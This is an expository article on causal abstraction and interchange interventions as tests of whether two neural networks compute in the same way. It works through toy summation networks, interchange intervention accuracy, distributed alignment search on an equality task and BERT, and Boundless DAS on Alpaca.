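# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as tests of whether two neural networks compute in the same way

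## What it means for two networks to compute in the same way

Causal abstraction is a mathematical relation between a detailed description of a system and a simpler one. It holds when changing part of the detailed description has the same effect as making the matching change in the simple one. Causality researchers developed it for systems such as gases, brains and electorates. In the 2020s, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithms that neural networks run, began to apply it to networks. In their basic experiment, the interchange intervention, they run a network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part produced by another input, and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

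The experiment tests one network against one algorithm, but it can also be used to compare two networks. Two networks are behaviourally equivalent when they give the same output on every input considered. They are mechanistically equivalent when they reach their outputs by the same internal computation, judged at a stated level of description. The level must be stated because the answer depends on it. Two networks are almost never the same when compared weight by weight, whereas all behaviourally equivalent networks are the same when only inputs and outputs are compared. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) look for explanations between these extremes, at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level.

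Networks can perform a task equally well using different mechanisms, in practice as well as in principle. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), thirty small recurrent networks all learned to track the parity of a binary sequence with 100% accuracy, but some needed two hidden units to carry the parity and others needed three or four. Some explanation methods cannot detect such differences. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a network's outputs near a given input, so it gives the same explanation for any two networks with the same behaviour.

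### Two ways to add three numbers

Two networks can both take three numbers a, b and c and return their sum, but compute it differently. Network 1 adds a and b, holds the result S = a + b in its middle layer with a copy of c, and then adds the two. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a network of this kind to explain its method. Network 2 instead holds T = b + c with a copy of a, and then adds those. Both networks return 6 on (1, 2, 3), and they agree on every other triple, so no list of inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

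The two networks differ in what would happen if an intermediate value were different. Increasing S by one while holding c fixed would make Network 1 return a sum that is too large by one. Network 2 has no such quantity to change. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) states the general principle that having a particular causal structure means satisfying a set of counterfactual statements about the effects of interventions.

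A simpler test is to look for S without intervening on the network, by training a small classifier, known as a probe, to predict a + b from the activations in the middle layer. A good score shows that the layer holds this information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose Network 2 had one more neuron, which held a + b and fed into nothing. A probe would find S there, although the output would not depend on that neuron. Geiger and colleagues (2021) construct a small network of this kind and conclude that probes cannot directly measure causal properties.

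### Causal models, interventions and alignments

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values, overriding their mechanisms and leaving all other mechanisms unchanged.

A neural network is a causal model in this sense. Its variables are the activations of its neurons, and its mechanisms are given by its weights and activation functions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example, a network for a Boolean function. On the input (0, 1), its two hidden neurons take the values −0.34 and 0.94, and its output is −1.2, which counts as "false" because it is below zero. If the first hidden neuron is fixed at 1.34 and the input stays the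 same, the output becomes 0.48, which counts as "true". Anyone with access to a network's weights can carry out such experiments exactly and as often as they like, whereas similar experiments on a brain or an economy are hard or impossible.

A high-level model is a small causal model, with named intermediate variables, that someone proposes to describe what a network computes. Two obvious candidates for the sum a + b + c are the S-model and the T-model. The S-model has inputs a, b and c, two intermediate variables (S = a + b and a copy of c), and an output that adds the two intermediate variables. The T-model has the same inputs and output rule, but its intermediate variables are T = b + c and a copy of a.

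Comparing a high-level model with a network requires an alignment between them. An alignment assigns each high-level variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and ignores any neurons that correspond to nothing. It also supplies a function for each group that turns the activations there into a value of the high-level variable. Geiger and colleagues showed in 2025 that every alignment breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. An algorithm that fits a network is thus the network with detail removed. Merging values allows a continuous activation to stand for something discrete, such as "true" or "seven".

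Neurons rarely divide into separate groups for each high-level variable. A network may spread one quantity over many neurons and use each neuron for several quantities. In that case, a researcher first applies an alignment map, an invertible function that converts the activations into new coordinates, and then groups those coordinates so that each group stands for one variable. The map is usually a rotation, which distributed alignment search (DAS) learns by gradient descent.

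With these pieces the central definition is short. Write L for the network, H for the high-level model, τ for the function that translates states of the network into states of the high-level model, and ω for the function that translates interventions. Then H is a causal abstraction of L when, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ( L under i ) = H under ω(i).

The definition requires two procedures to produce the same state of the high-level model. In the first, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. In the second, we translate the same intervention, apply it to the high-level model, and run that model.

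### Where the theory comes from

The idea of grouping many small variables into a few large ones goes back at least to work by Herbert Simon and Albert Ando in 1961. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) gave the requirement that the two routes agree its modern form in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, and called the relation an exact transformation. Their motivating example was total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. The results were contradictory because the total is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, one harmful to the heart and one protective, so two diets could raise it by the same amount and have opposite effects. A sum is a legitimate high-level variable only if everything downstream depends on its parts through the sum alone. Total cholesterol fails this condition, but S in Network 1 meets it because the output depends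 on a and b only through a + b.

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) argues that the definition of exact transformation is far too permissive. Any two deterministic models, even ones with nothing in common, are exact transformations of each other if each has a single background context and the only intervention allowed is the empty one, which changes nothing. With so few interventions allowed, almost nothing constrains the match.

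Beckers and Halpern also give a less extreme example. In one model, a binary variable X₂ copies X₁; in the other, X₁ and X₂ have no influence on each other. Suppose an experimenter can set only X₁ in the first model, and in the second can only set both variables at once, always to the same value. Every permitted experiment then has the same result in both models, although only the first contains a causal link. Beckers and Halpern grant that the two models work the same way in a sense, as far as these interventions go, but they object to the free choice of which intervention corresponds to which. In their stricter definitions, the translation of states determines the translation of interventions. The strictest, constructive abstraction, also requires every high-level variable to have its own separate group of low-level variables. Interpretability researchers adopted this notion, and the definition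 of an alignment above encodes it.

Geiger and colleagues (2021) turned causal abstraction into a procedure for studying networks. The researcher states an algorithm as a causal model, searches the network for places that might correspond to the model's variables, and tests each candidate with interchange interventions. Geiger and colleagues tried this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences with nested quantifiers and negations. A network built on the language model BERT reached 88% accuracy and partly realised the tree-shaped algorithm that had generated the labels. An older type of recurrent network reached 46% and showed no sign of realising the algorithm. The experiment already compared two networks' mechanisms, but the comparison was easy because the networks also behaved very differently.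 The 2025 paper extended the theory to quantities that overlapping sets of neurons share, which require alignment maps.

### Swapping an intermediate value

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. While the network processes the base input, the experimenter replaces part of its state with the value that part takes on the source input. She then does the same in the high-level model, using the same two inputs and the variable she has aligned with that part, and compares the two outputs.

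Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input be (4, 5, 9). In Network 1, S is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. When the source value of S replaces the base value, the network adds 9 to the base's c and returns 12, as does the S-model. In Network 2, T is 14 on the source. When this value replaces the base value of T, the network adds 14 to the base's a and returns 15, as does the T-model. The two networks return different outputs after these swaps, although they return the same output on every ordinary input.

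Whether a swap can distinguish two algorithms depends on the choice of source. The 2021 paper illustrates the swap with the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6). For this pair, the S-model gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 and the T-model gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, so the swap cannot distinguish them. A single successful swap is therefore weak evidence, but the paper's criterion avoids this problem by requiring agreement on all pairs of inputs.

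Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures agreement over many pairs. Let N be the network, Z the part of its state under test, H the high-level model and V the variable that Z supposedly carries. Write Z(s) and V(s) for the values these take on a source input s. Then

IIA = Pr[ N(b; Z ← Z(s)) = H(b; V ← V(s)) ],

where the base b and the source s come from some stated distribution over pairs of inputs, and the arrow marks a replacement. In the general version, which Geiger and colleagues give in the 2025 paper, the probability ranges over all interventions that the alignment can translate, including those that replace several variables at once, each from a source of its own. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

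The procedure does not require us to specify how the activations encode V. It treats the activation that the source input produces as representing V's value on that input. These assignments can conflict. In Network 2, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 2, 3) both give T = 5, but S is 3 for the first and 6 for the second. If T represented S, the activation 5 would have to represent both 3 and 6, so the abstraction relation cannot hold when S is aligned with T.

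Suppose a researcher wrongly believes that the neuron holding T in Network 2 holds S, and tests it accordingly. If the source's numbers are a′, b′ and c′, the network returns a + b′ + c′ after the swap, whereas the S-model predicts a′ + b′ + c. The two are equal exactly when a′ − a = c′ − c. This happens with probability 6.7% if all the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, and 37.5% if they are random bits, because differences between bits can only be −1, 0 or 1 and so coincide much more often. The same wrong hypothesis about the same network therefore scores higher when the inputs are bits.

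| Inputs | Output compared | IIA when T is tested as S |
|---|---|---|
| Random digits | The sum | 6.7% |
| Random bits | The sum | 37.5% |
| Random digits or bits | Whether the sum is odd or even | 50% |
| Runs such as (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) | The sum | 100% |

The true location of S in Network 1 scores 100% in every row. A wrong hypothesis scores well below 50% on random digits but exactly 50% when only parity counts, so interpreting an IIA score requires calculating or measuring what a wrong alignment would score on the same inputs. A researcher can do better by choosing pairs on which the rival hypotheses disagree. Keeping only pairs with a′ − a ≠ c′ − c reduces the wrong alignment's score to zero and leaves the correct one's at 100%.

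It is also hard to tell from a low score what has gone wrong. Suppose the researcher had tested a dead neuron, which has no effect on the output. Swapping it leaves the output at a + b + c, which matches the S-model's prediction when a′ + b′ = a + b. This too has a probability of 6.7% for digits and 37.5% for bits. As candidates for S, T and the dead neuron therefore have the same IIA, even though T does half of Network 2's computation and the dead neuron does none.

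One failed alignment also doesn't rule out the algorithm, because S might be somewhere else in the network. In this example, we can check every place. On random digits, swapping the copy of a in Network 2 gives 10% agreement with the S-model, and swapping it together with T also gives 10%. A better alignment map might give higher agreement, but none can reach 100%. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) produce the same values in Network 2's middle layer, a = 1 and T = 5, but S is 3 for the first and 4 for the second. Swapping in middle-layer values from either input must therefore have the same effect on Network 2, while the S-model predicts different effects. This argument seldom works for trained networks, because their layers are wide and lose much less information.

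A perfect IIA doesn't always imply a valid causal abstraction. In an Alignment Forum post comparing several tests of this kind, Erik points out that IIA compares only final outputs, whereas causal abstraction also requires the intermediate variables to match. An algorithm can therefore contain invented parts as long as they never affect the output. For example, we could add a variable U = a × b to the S-model that affects no other variable, and align U with a dead neuron. Swapping their values never changes either model's output, so this pairing gets an IIA of 100% even though no part of the network computes a × b. Erik notes that perfect IIA on all pairs does imply a valid abstraction when the high-level model has a single intermediate variable, but it may not when there are several.

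Swapping variables one at a time weakens the test further. Erik's example is a network that makes several copies of one computation and returns the majority answer. Replacing a single copy never changes the majority. A description can therefore assign the copies quite different jobs and still pass, as long as no single swap changes the answer in the description either. Swapping several variables together, from different sources, shows that the description is false, but it requires many more cases. Three digits make 1,000 possible inputs, which gives a million pairs of base and source for one variable and a billion combinations for two variables with a source each. Researchers sample from these, and Erik thinks a modest sample is plausibly enough, though he is unsure how much of the test's strictness remains.

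### From one network to two

Two networks are usually compared with each other through a shared high-level model. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), networks share an interpretation if the same reference algorithm is a causal abstraction of each of them. The reference algorithm in that work is a small transformer compiled from an explicit program. The networks have two to six layers, two to eight attention heads per model setting, and internal vectors of 32 to 2,048 numbers. Networks of such different shapes have no neuron-by-neuron correspondence to look for, but each can be compared to the same algorithm.

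A claim that two networks are mechanistically equivalent depends on the choice of a high-level model, a class of alignment maps, and a set of inputs. The claim is that, on those inputs, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of each network under some map from that class. The map can differ between the two networks.

All three parameters can change the verdict. In the sum example, changing the set of inputs is enough. If the inputs are restricted to runs of consecutive numbers, T is always S + 2, so each sum determines the other. Network 2 then passes every test for the S-model, including a test of its copy of a as the model's copy of c, and the two networks are mechanistically equivalent with respect to the S-model on those inputs. They are no longer equivalent if the inputs also include a triple such as (4, 5, 9). A report that the two networks add in the same way would therefore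 be misleading if it relied only on runs of consecutive numbers and didn't say so.

The test is easier to pass when it allows a wider class of maps. Any pair of networks that passes with rotations also passes with arbitrary invertible functions, and some pairs pass only with the latter. A match is therefore stronger evidence that two networks compute in the same way when the class is narrow, while a failure is stronger evidence against it when the class is wide. In the 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues decline to fix the class in advance. They worry that allowing only linear maps would rule out structure that networks use, and they prefer to treat each way of dividing up a network as an empirical hypothesis.

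The high-level model has to describe something inside the network. As the 2025 paper observes, any input–output behaviour has a model with no intermediate variables, in which the inputs lead straight to the output. For the sum, this model is "return a + b + c". It describes nothing inside the network and has no intermediate variable to swap, so the test is ordinary accuracy. Networks 1 and 2 both match it perfectly, as does any other network that adds three numbers correctly. Any two behaviourally equivalent networks share at least this algorithm, so saying that two networks share an algorithm is uninformative unless one names the algorithm or at least requires it to have intermediate variables.

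Even with that requirement, sharing an algorithm is a poor definition of computing in the same way, because one network can share an algorithm with a second, and the second with a third, without the first and third sharing one. Network 3, for example, copies a, b and c into its middle layer and adds all three in a single step at the output. If we group the copies of a and b and let their sum stand for S, swapping that pair from the source (4, 5, 9) into the base (1, 2, 3) gives 12, and in general a′ + b′ + c. The S-model is therefore a causal abstraction of Network 3. If we group the copies of b and c instead, swapping that pair gives 15, and in general a + b′ + c′, so the T-model is also a causal abstraction of Network 3.

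Network 3 therefore shares the S-model with Network 1 and the T-model with Network 2. Networks 1 and 2 share only the trivial model, because each has lost the information that the other's algorithm uses. If two networks computed in the same way whenever they both matched some nontrivial algorithm, Network 1 would compute like Network 3, and Network 3 like Network 2, but Network 1 would not compute like Network 2.

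Network 3 matches the S-model even if one objects that it never really forms a + b, because the definition requires only that the output depend on a and b through their sum. Excluding such matches would require an added condition, for instance that a single neuron or a single direction in the layer carry S. Even that would fail to exclude Network 3, since a rotation of the layer gives a direction along which a + b varies, and exchanging the values along it has the same effect on the sum as exchanging both a and b.

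The relation between a system and its abstractions is transitive when the abstractions are exact. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that if a simple model is an exact transformation of an intermediate one, and the intermediate one is an exact transformation of a detailed one, then the simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one. Transitivity can fail between networks when different pairs are matched through different algorithms. If the algorithm, the class of maps and the inputs are held fixed, this problem disappears, at least for perfect matches. For example, if Networks 1 and 3 and some fourth network all match the S-model, then all three are equivalent in that respect. Imperfect matches allow more disagreement. Two networks that each agree with the S-model on 90% of the same swaps can still disagree with each other on as many as 20% of them.

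## Learning where a variable is stored: the hierarchical equality task

In the sum example, we knew what each neuron held because we had designed the networks. We don't know this for a trained network, so before we can test it against an algorithm, we must find where it stores the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by gradient descent. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced the method with an experiment on a small network that compares pairs of objects.

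### The task and three algorithms that solve it

The network receives four objects and must decide whether

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one does. For example, the answer is "true" for AABB and ABCD, and "false" for ABCC and BBCD. The task is called hierarchical equality because the outer equality compares two relations instead of two objects.

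The hierarchical equality task comes from research on animal cognition. In a related task, an ape has to match one pair of identical objects, AA, to another such pair, BB, and only great apes with long language experience or special training succeed. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, gave equality tasks to neural networks because researchers disagreed about whether networks without built-in symbols could learn equality. They found that a network that receives each object as a random vector can extend equality to objects it has never seen, but a network with a separate input neuron for each object cannot. They tested on objects absent from training, so memorising pairs could not help.

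The DAS experiment compares three algorithms for the task. The both-equalities model computes E₁ = (x₁ = x₂) and E₂ = (x₃ = x₄), then compares them. The left-equality model computes only E₁ and leaves the rest to the final step. The first-object model's only intermediate variable is a copy of x₁. All three answer every input correctly, so only swapping intermediate values between inputs can distinguish them. For example, when the base is BBCD, whose answer is "false", and the source is AACC, swapping E₁ changes nothing because the left pair matches in both inputs. Swapping the copy of x₁ makes the model compare A with B, so neither pair matches and the answer becomes "true".

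The left-equality model is the both-equalities model with E₂ dropped, so any network that matches the larger model perfectly also matches the smaller one.

### When a variable has no neurons of its own

The small Boolean network from the previous section shows why matching variables to neurons can fail. It takes two bits, p and q, and returns "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden neurons are

H₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and H₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

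and its output counts as "true" when H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 is positive. The obvious high-level model stores p and q separately and then combines them. Suppose we align its copy of p with H₁, and swap from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). The model now has p = 1 and q = 1, so it returns "true". In the network, H₁ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 and the output is −0.26, which is "false". Using H₂ instead gives −0.86, also "false".

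The network stores both bits, but each neuron mixes them. Rotating (H₁, H₂) by 20° gives new coordinates that equal p and q exactly. If we swap the coordinate for p and rotate back, the hidden neurons become 0.60 and 1.28 and the output is 0.08, or "true", as the model predicts. With the neuron alignment, only this pair of inputs fails out of the sixteen possible pairs, so the wrong alignment still has an IIA of 94%.

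Even when a variable is stored in a set of individual neurons, there are often too many possible sets to test. A layer of 32 neurons has about 600 million subsets of size 16. At the speed measured in the DAS experiments, roughly one subset per second, testing them all would take 19 years. Testing every subset of 32 among the 768 activations of the language model BERT would take an estimated 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. DAS took about 8 minutes on the equality task and 18 on BERT.

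### How DAS works

DAS replaces the search over neurons with a search over rotations:

1. Choose a layer of the network, and a number k of coordinates for each high-level variable.
2. Run the network on the base and the source, and record the layer's activations, h_b and h_s.
3. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix R, which re-expresses them along new perpendicular axes without changing lengths or angles.
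4. In the base's rotated activations, replace the k coordinates for the variable under test with the source's.
5. Multiply by the inverse of R to get back to ordinary activations, and run the remaining layers.
6. Make the matching swap in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs.
7. Adjust R to make agreement more likely, leaving the network and the algorithm unchanged, and repeat with other pairs.

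Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the rotation, swap and return as one formula:

h′ = Rᵀ[(I − Π)R h_b + Π R h_s].

Here I is the identity matrix, Rᵀ is the inverse of R, and Π keeps the k chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. The loss that R minimises is

Loss(R) = − Σ log P_R( H(b; V ← V(s)) ),

where the sum runs over sampled pairs of base and source. As before, H(b; V ← V(s)) is the algorithm's answer after the swap. P_R is the probability that the network gives to this answer when h′ replaces h_b. Gradient descent uses this probability because IIA only counts right and wrong answers, so a small change in R usually leaves it unchanged. If the algorithm has several intermediate variables, each has its own block of coordinates and can take its value from its own source.

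In the Boolean example, R has a single parameter, the angle. An angle of 0° is the neuron alignment and scores 94%. The rotation that scores 100% is not unique, because the output only has to fall on the correct side of zero, and it does so for any angle between about 14° and 23°.

Reordering the neurons is an orthogonal map, so the best rotation scores at least as high as the best assignment of neurons. But gradient descent may miss the best rotation, so the experimenters ran it from three random starting points and kept the best result. A DAS score is still a lower bound on what rotations can achieve for that layer and k.

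Researchers still have to choose the layer and k. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) object that DAS requires a brute-force search over locations in the network, and they try to automate that search. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that k also has to be searched for manually. The full matrix can also be very large, and would have about 15 billion entries for the activations of a whole BERT input. *RAVEL* (2024) and *MIB* (2025), two benchmarks for interpretability methods, therefore learn only the k vectors that span the subspace, a reduction that matters when DAS is applied to large language models.

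### Results on the equality network

The equality network had three hidden layers, with 16 neurons each in one version and 32 in another. After training on 1.92 million examples, it answered perfectly on new random vectors. For each algorithm, the experimenters generated 640,000 swaps and trained a rotation on them.

They compared DAS with two alignments that use whole neurons. The closest neuron alignment comes from rounding the learned rotation to a reordering of the neurons. The best window is the highest-scoring block of adjacent neurons. The DAS rows below are for the 16-neuron network with k = 8, and chance is about 50%.

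| Algorithm | Alignment | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | DAS | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Both equalities | Closest neurons | 73% | 56% | 48% |
| Both equalities | Best window | 60% | 56% | 52% |
| Left equality | DAS | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Left equality | Closest neurons | 60% | 50% | 49% |
| Left equality | Best window | 64% | 64% | 57% |
| First object | DAS | 52% | 53% | 51% |
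| First object | Closest neurons | 46% | 47% | 48% |
| First object | Best window | 50% | 51% | 54% |

In layer 1, the both-equalities model fits perfectly, and every neuron alignment in the comparison fits much worse. The subspaces can be small, since one coordinate per variable gives 88% and two give 97%. In the 32-neuron network, the both-equalities model reaches 99%. The first-object model stays near chance in every hidden layer, although it solves the task just as well.

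By layer 3, even the both-equalities model scores at chance, probably because the network has already combined the two equalities. If a layer holds only the final answer, a swap can transfer the source's whole answer but not E₁ alone, and the result agrees with the model half the time. In that case, the low score is evidence about where the network stores E₁ and E₂ and doesn't count against the algorithm.

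Gradient descent sometimes failed to find the best rotation. The rotation that scores 100% for both equalities should also score about 100% for the left equality alone, since the predictions for E₁ are the same, but the best rotation trained for the left equality alone reached only 90%. In layer 3, the best window for the left equality scored 57%, while the best rotation that DAS learned scored 50%.

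The comparison with neurons is also weaker than it looks. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so windows of adjacent neurons are an arbitrary sample of the possible sets. For both equalities in layer 1, the closest neuron alignment scored 73% and the best window only 60%, so the window search missed better sets. There are only 12,870 ways to divide 16 neurons into eight for E₁ and eight for E₂. Trying them all at one second each would have taken under four hours and found the best division for the smaller network.

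A subspace that appears to encode E₁ might instead store the objects themselves, with later layers comparing them. To check this, the experimenters froze the learned rotation and trained another inside the E₁ subspace to look for a part that behaved like a copy of x₁. IIA stayed at 50–51%. They concluded that the network encodes an abstract equality relation and does not merely store the identities of its inputs.

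The test does count against a linear copy of x₁, but it does not show that the subspace holds only a truth value. Geiger, in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, builds a network by hand whose first layer holds the positive and negative parts of x₁ − x₂ and x₃ − x₄. If d₁ and d₂ are the total absolute differences within the two pairs, its output is

|d₁ − d₂| − 0.999999(d₁ + d₂),

where a positive value means "false". The output is zero when both pairs match, slightly positive when one does, and negative when neither does, except in extreme cases. Four neurons per pair match the both-equalities model on all 2,048 swaps in the tutorial's test. Those neurons hold the difference between two objects, which is much more than a truth value, and the alignment counts every nonzero difference as "unequal". Since the difference does not determine x₁, this network would also fail the search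 for a copy of x₁.

As a control, the experimenters ran DAS on untrained networks whose accuracy on the task was at chance. They treated this as a check that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, so wide layers evidently contain enough random structure for a rotation to have some success. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) later repeated the equality experiment with non-linear maps.

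### The same score for a different kind of storage

The other founding experiment used BERT, trained further on sentence pairs that differ in one word. "Someone in a taxi" entails "someone in a car", because a taxi is a kind of car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "not playing sitars" does not entail "not playing instruments". The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. It returns the relation between the words, reversed if there is a negation.

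BERT solved the task perfectly. In the vector BERT uses for classification, DAS found a perfect match in layer 9, with 256 coordinates for each variable. The same setting gave 67% in layer 7 and 86% in layer 11, and the closest neuron alignment gave 51%. All nine published window-search figures for BERT are identical to those for the equality network, probably because of a copying error, so they are best ignored.

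Searching inside the subspace gave the opposite result here. Half of the subspace for the relation between the words behaved like a copy of one word's identity, with an IIA of up to 98%. The experimenters concluded that what had looked like a representation of entailment was a "data structure" containing the two words. BERT apparently compares the words after layer 9.

Both networks therefore matched their algorithms perfectly, but only the equality network seemed to have computed the relation by the layer under test. Causal abstraction allows this because it can merge many low-level states into one high-level value. The layer may store the words "taxi" and "car" or only the relation "entails", provided later layers respond to the pair only through that relation. Two networks could therefore match the same algorithm at the same layer even if one had finished a step that the other had not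 yet performed. Detecting this difference requires testing a more detailed algorithm.

The accuracies in both experiments were measured on the swaps used to train the rotations, although the experimenters also plotted accuracy on unseen swaps. Overfitting is unlikely in the equality network, where a 16-dimensional rotation has 120 free parameters and was trained on 640,000 examples. Accuracy on unseen swaps matters much more for BERT, where a 768-dimensional rotation has almost 295,000 free parameters and was trained on at most 24,000 examples.

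### What a match licenses and what it assumes

A perfect score on a good sample of swaps justifies the claim that, on inputs of this kind, exchanging this subspace affects the network's output just as exchanging the variable affects the algorithm's output. A lower score supports an approximate version of the claim. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* recommends comparing scores across algorithms to see which approximates the network best. We can conclude less from a poor score, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or too small a k, gradient descent may have stopped early, or there may be no linear subspace that holds the variable.

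The assumption that one does is a form of the linear representation hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022 as the claim that networks represent features of their inputs as directions in activation space. An early motivation was that adding one fixed vector to the representation of "king" gives roughly that of "queen". In the strong version of the hypothesis, networks represent all features this way, and in the weak version they represent some. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version almost certainly false for transformer language models. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version cannot be refuted, since its defenders can always say that it doesn't cover the feature in a counterexample. They propose stating the hypothesis for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time, and specifying whether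 the claim is that the layer contains the feature or that the network uses it. A DAS result fits this format well, as a claim that the network uses the feature.

DAS does not require a variable to be stored along a single direction, because k can be larger than one. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is evidence that not all features are one-dimensional. A circle lies in a plane, so DAS with k = 2 could in principle move the day intact from one input to another. The onion-like representations that some recurrent networks use are harder for DAS to handle. Different distances from the centre along the same direction stand for different kinds of thing, so exchanging the values along that direction may exchange several variables at once.

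DAS is also limited because it gives each variable its own perpendicular axes, and a layer has only as many perpendicular axes as it has neurons. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can hold exponentially more linear features than neurons and still allow linear readout. The directions of these features must then overlap, so swapping one feature can disturb others.

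The definition of causal abstraction allows non-linear maps. The DAS researchers used rotations, which are linear, partly because non-linear maps were hard to compute. They also expected the linear connections inside networks to make non-linear maps unnecessary in practice.

Restricting the maps to linear ones does, however, distinguish some algorithms. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit for a binary version of the equality task that computes E₁ and, separately, the final answer, but has no variable for E₂. E₂ is true exactly when E₁ and the answer are equal, so an invertible map can replace the answer with E₂ and turn the circuit into the both-equalities model. That map has to test whether two bits are equal, which no rotation can do. The two circuits therefore count as the same algorithm if any invertible map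 is allowed, but not if only rotations are.

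## What a partial match means: language models on small reasoning tasks

The best rotation for the equality network scored 100%. Language models usually score well above chance and well below 100%, and such scores are harder to read. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an analysis is mostly right when 70% of its swaps succeed, or whether its algorithm could still be a completely misleading description of the network. Both are possible, because at least four situations can produce such a score:

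- The algorithm is wrong, but its predictions often coincide with what the network does.
- The algorithm is right, but the test swaps the wrong part of the network, or only some of the places that hold the variable.
- The network uses the algorithm on some inputs and does something else on the rest.
- The network uses the algorithm but often makes mistakes, while the algorithm itself is always correct.

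### Four algorithms for a price range

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran into several of these problems when they extended DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. They gave Alpaca a price range and an amount, and told it to answer "yes" only if the amount fell within the range. Prices lay between $0.00 and $9.99, and every range was between $2.50 and $7.50 wide because Alpaca made too many errors on narrower and wider ones. Even with these limits, it answered only 85% of the questions correctly.

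The experiment compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. The left-boundary model stores whether the amount is above the lower bound. The two-boundary model also stores whether it is below the upper bound. The midpoint model stores the middle of the range, then compares the amount's distance from that midpoint with half the range's width. The bracket model stores the range itself.

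Suppose the base question is whether $1.50 lies between $2.50 and $7.50, and the source question is whether $9.50 lies between $3.50 and $8.50. The answer to both is "no". Swapping in the source's lower-bound check changes the base answer to "yes", because $9.50 is above $3.50 and $1.50 is below $7.50. Swapping in the source's midpoint or whole range leaves the answer at "no".

Alpaca represents each token, a word or piece of a word, with 4,096 numbers per layer, so trying every subspace size with ordinary DAS would take thousands of runs. Wu and colleagues developed a version called Boundless DAS, which learns the size together with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate i a weight

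mᵢ = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β),

where b₁ and b₂ are the edges of the variable's block of coordinates, and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The coordinate's new value is mᵢ times the source value plus (1 − mᵢ) times the base value. Moving an edge slightly changes the weights slightly, so gradient descent can adjust the edges. During training, β falls from 50 to 0.1, which pushes the weights towards 0 or 1, and the final test rounds them. In successful runs, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the coordinates.

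The search covered seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. The table gives the best score for each algorithm and the approximate score of a random rotation.

| Algorithm | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 90% | 50% |
| Two boundaries | 86% | 50% |
| Midpoint | 70% | 60% |
| Bracket | 72% | 60% |

The midpoint and bracket models have a higher floor because of how often their swaps should change the answer. Their best scores are 10 and 12 points above that floor, while the boundary models' best scores are 40 and 36 points above theirs.

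A random rotation is also an easy baseline to beat, since training can raise the score without finding the variable. To check this, Wu and colleagues ran the search on a LLaMA network with random weights, which had almost 0% accuracy on the task. IIA still reached 69% for some tokens, about the same as always giving the most common answer (66%). Some of the learned subspaces pushed the network towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between the two. The midpoint and bracket scores are barely higher than 69%.

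The boundary alignments generalize better to changed prompts. When the experimenters trained the left-boundary alignment on the range $5.49–$8.49 and tested it on $2.51–$5.51, it scored 95%. The two-boundary alignment still scored 83% both when they put an irrelevant sentence before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The alignments from the random network fell to 0% on all these checks.

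The bracket model's low score shows only that the search found no good match for the range in the tokens it covered, where it did find one for the boundary checks. Those tokens all come after the bounds in the prompt, so the score does not rule out that Alpaca represents the range earlier. Exchanging all the tokens that state the bounds amounts to giving Alpaca a new question, so at that point the bracket model would match about as often as Alpaca answers correctly.

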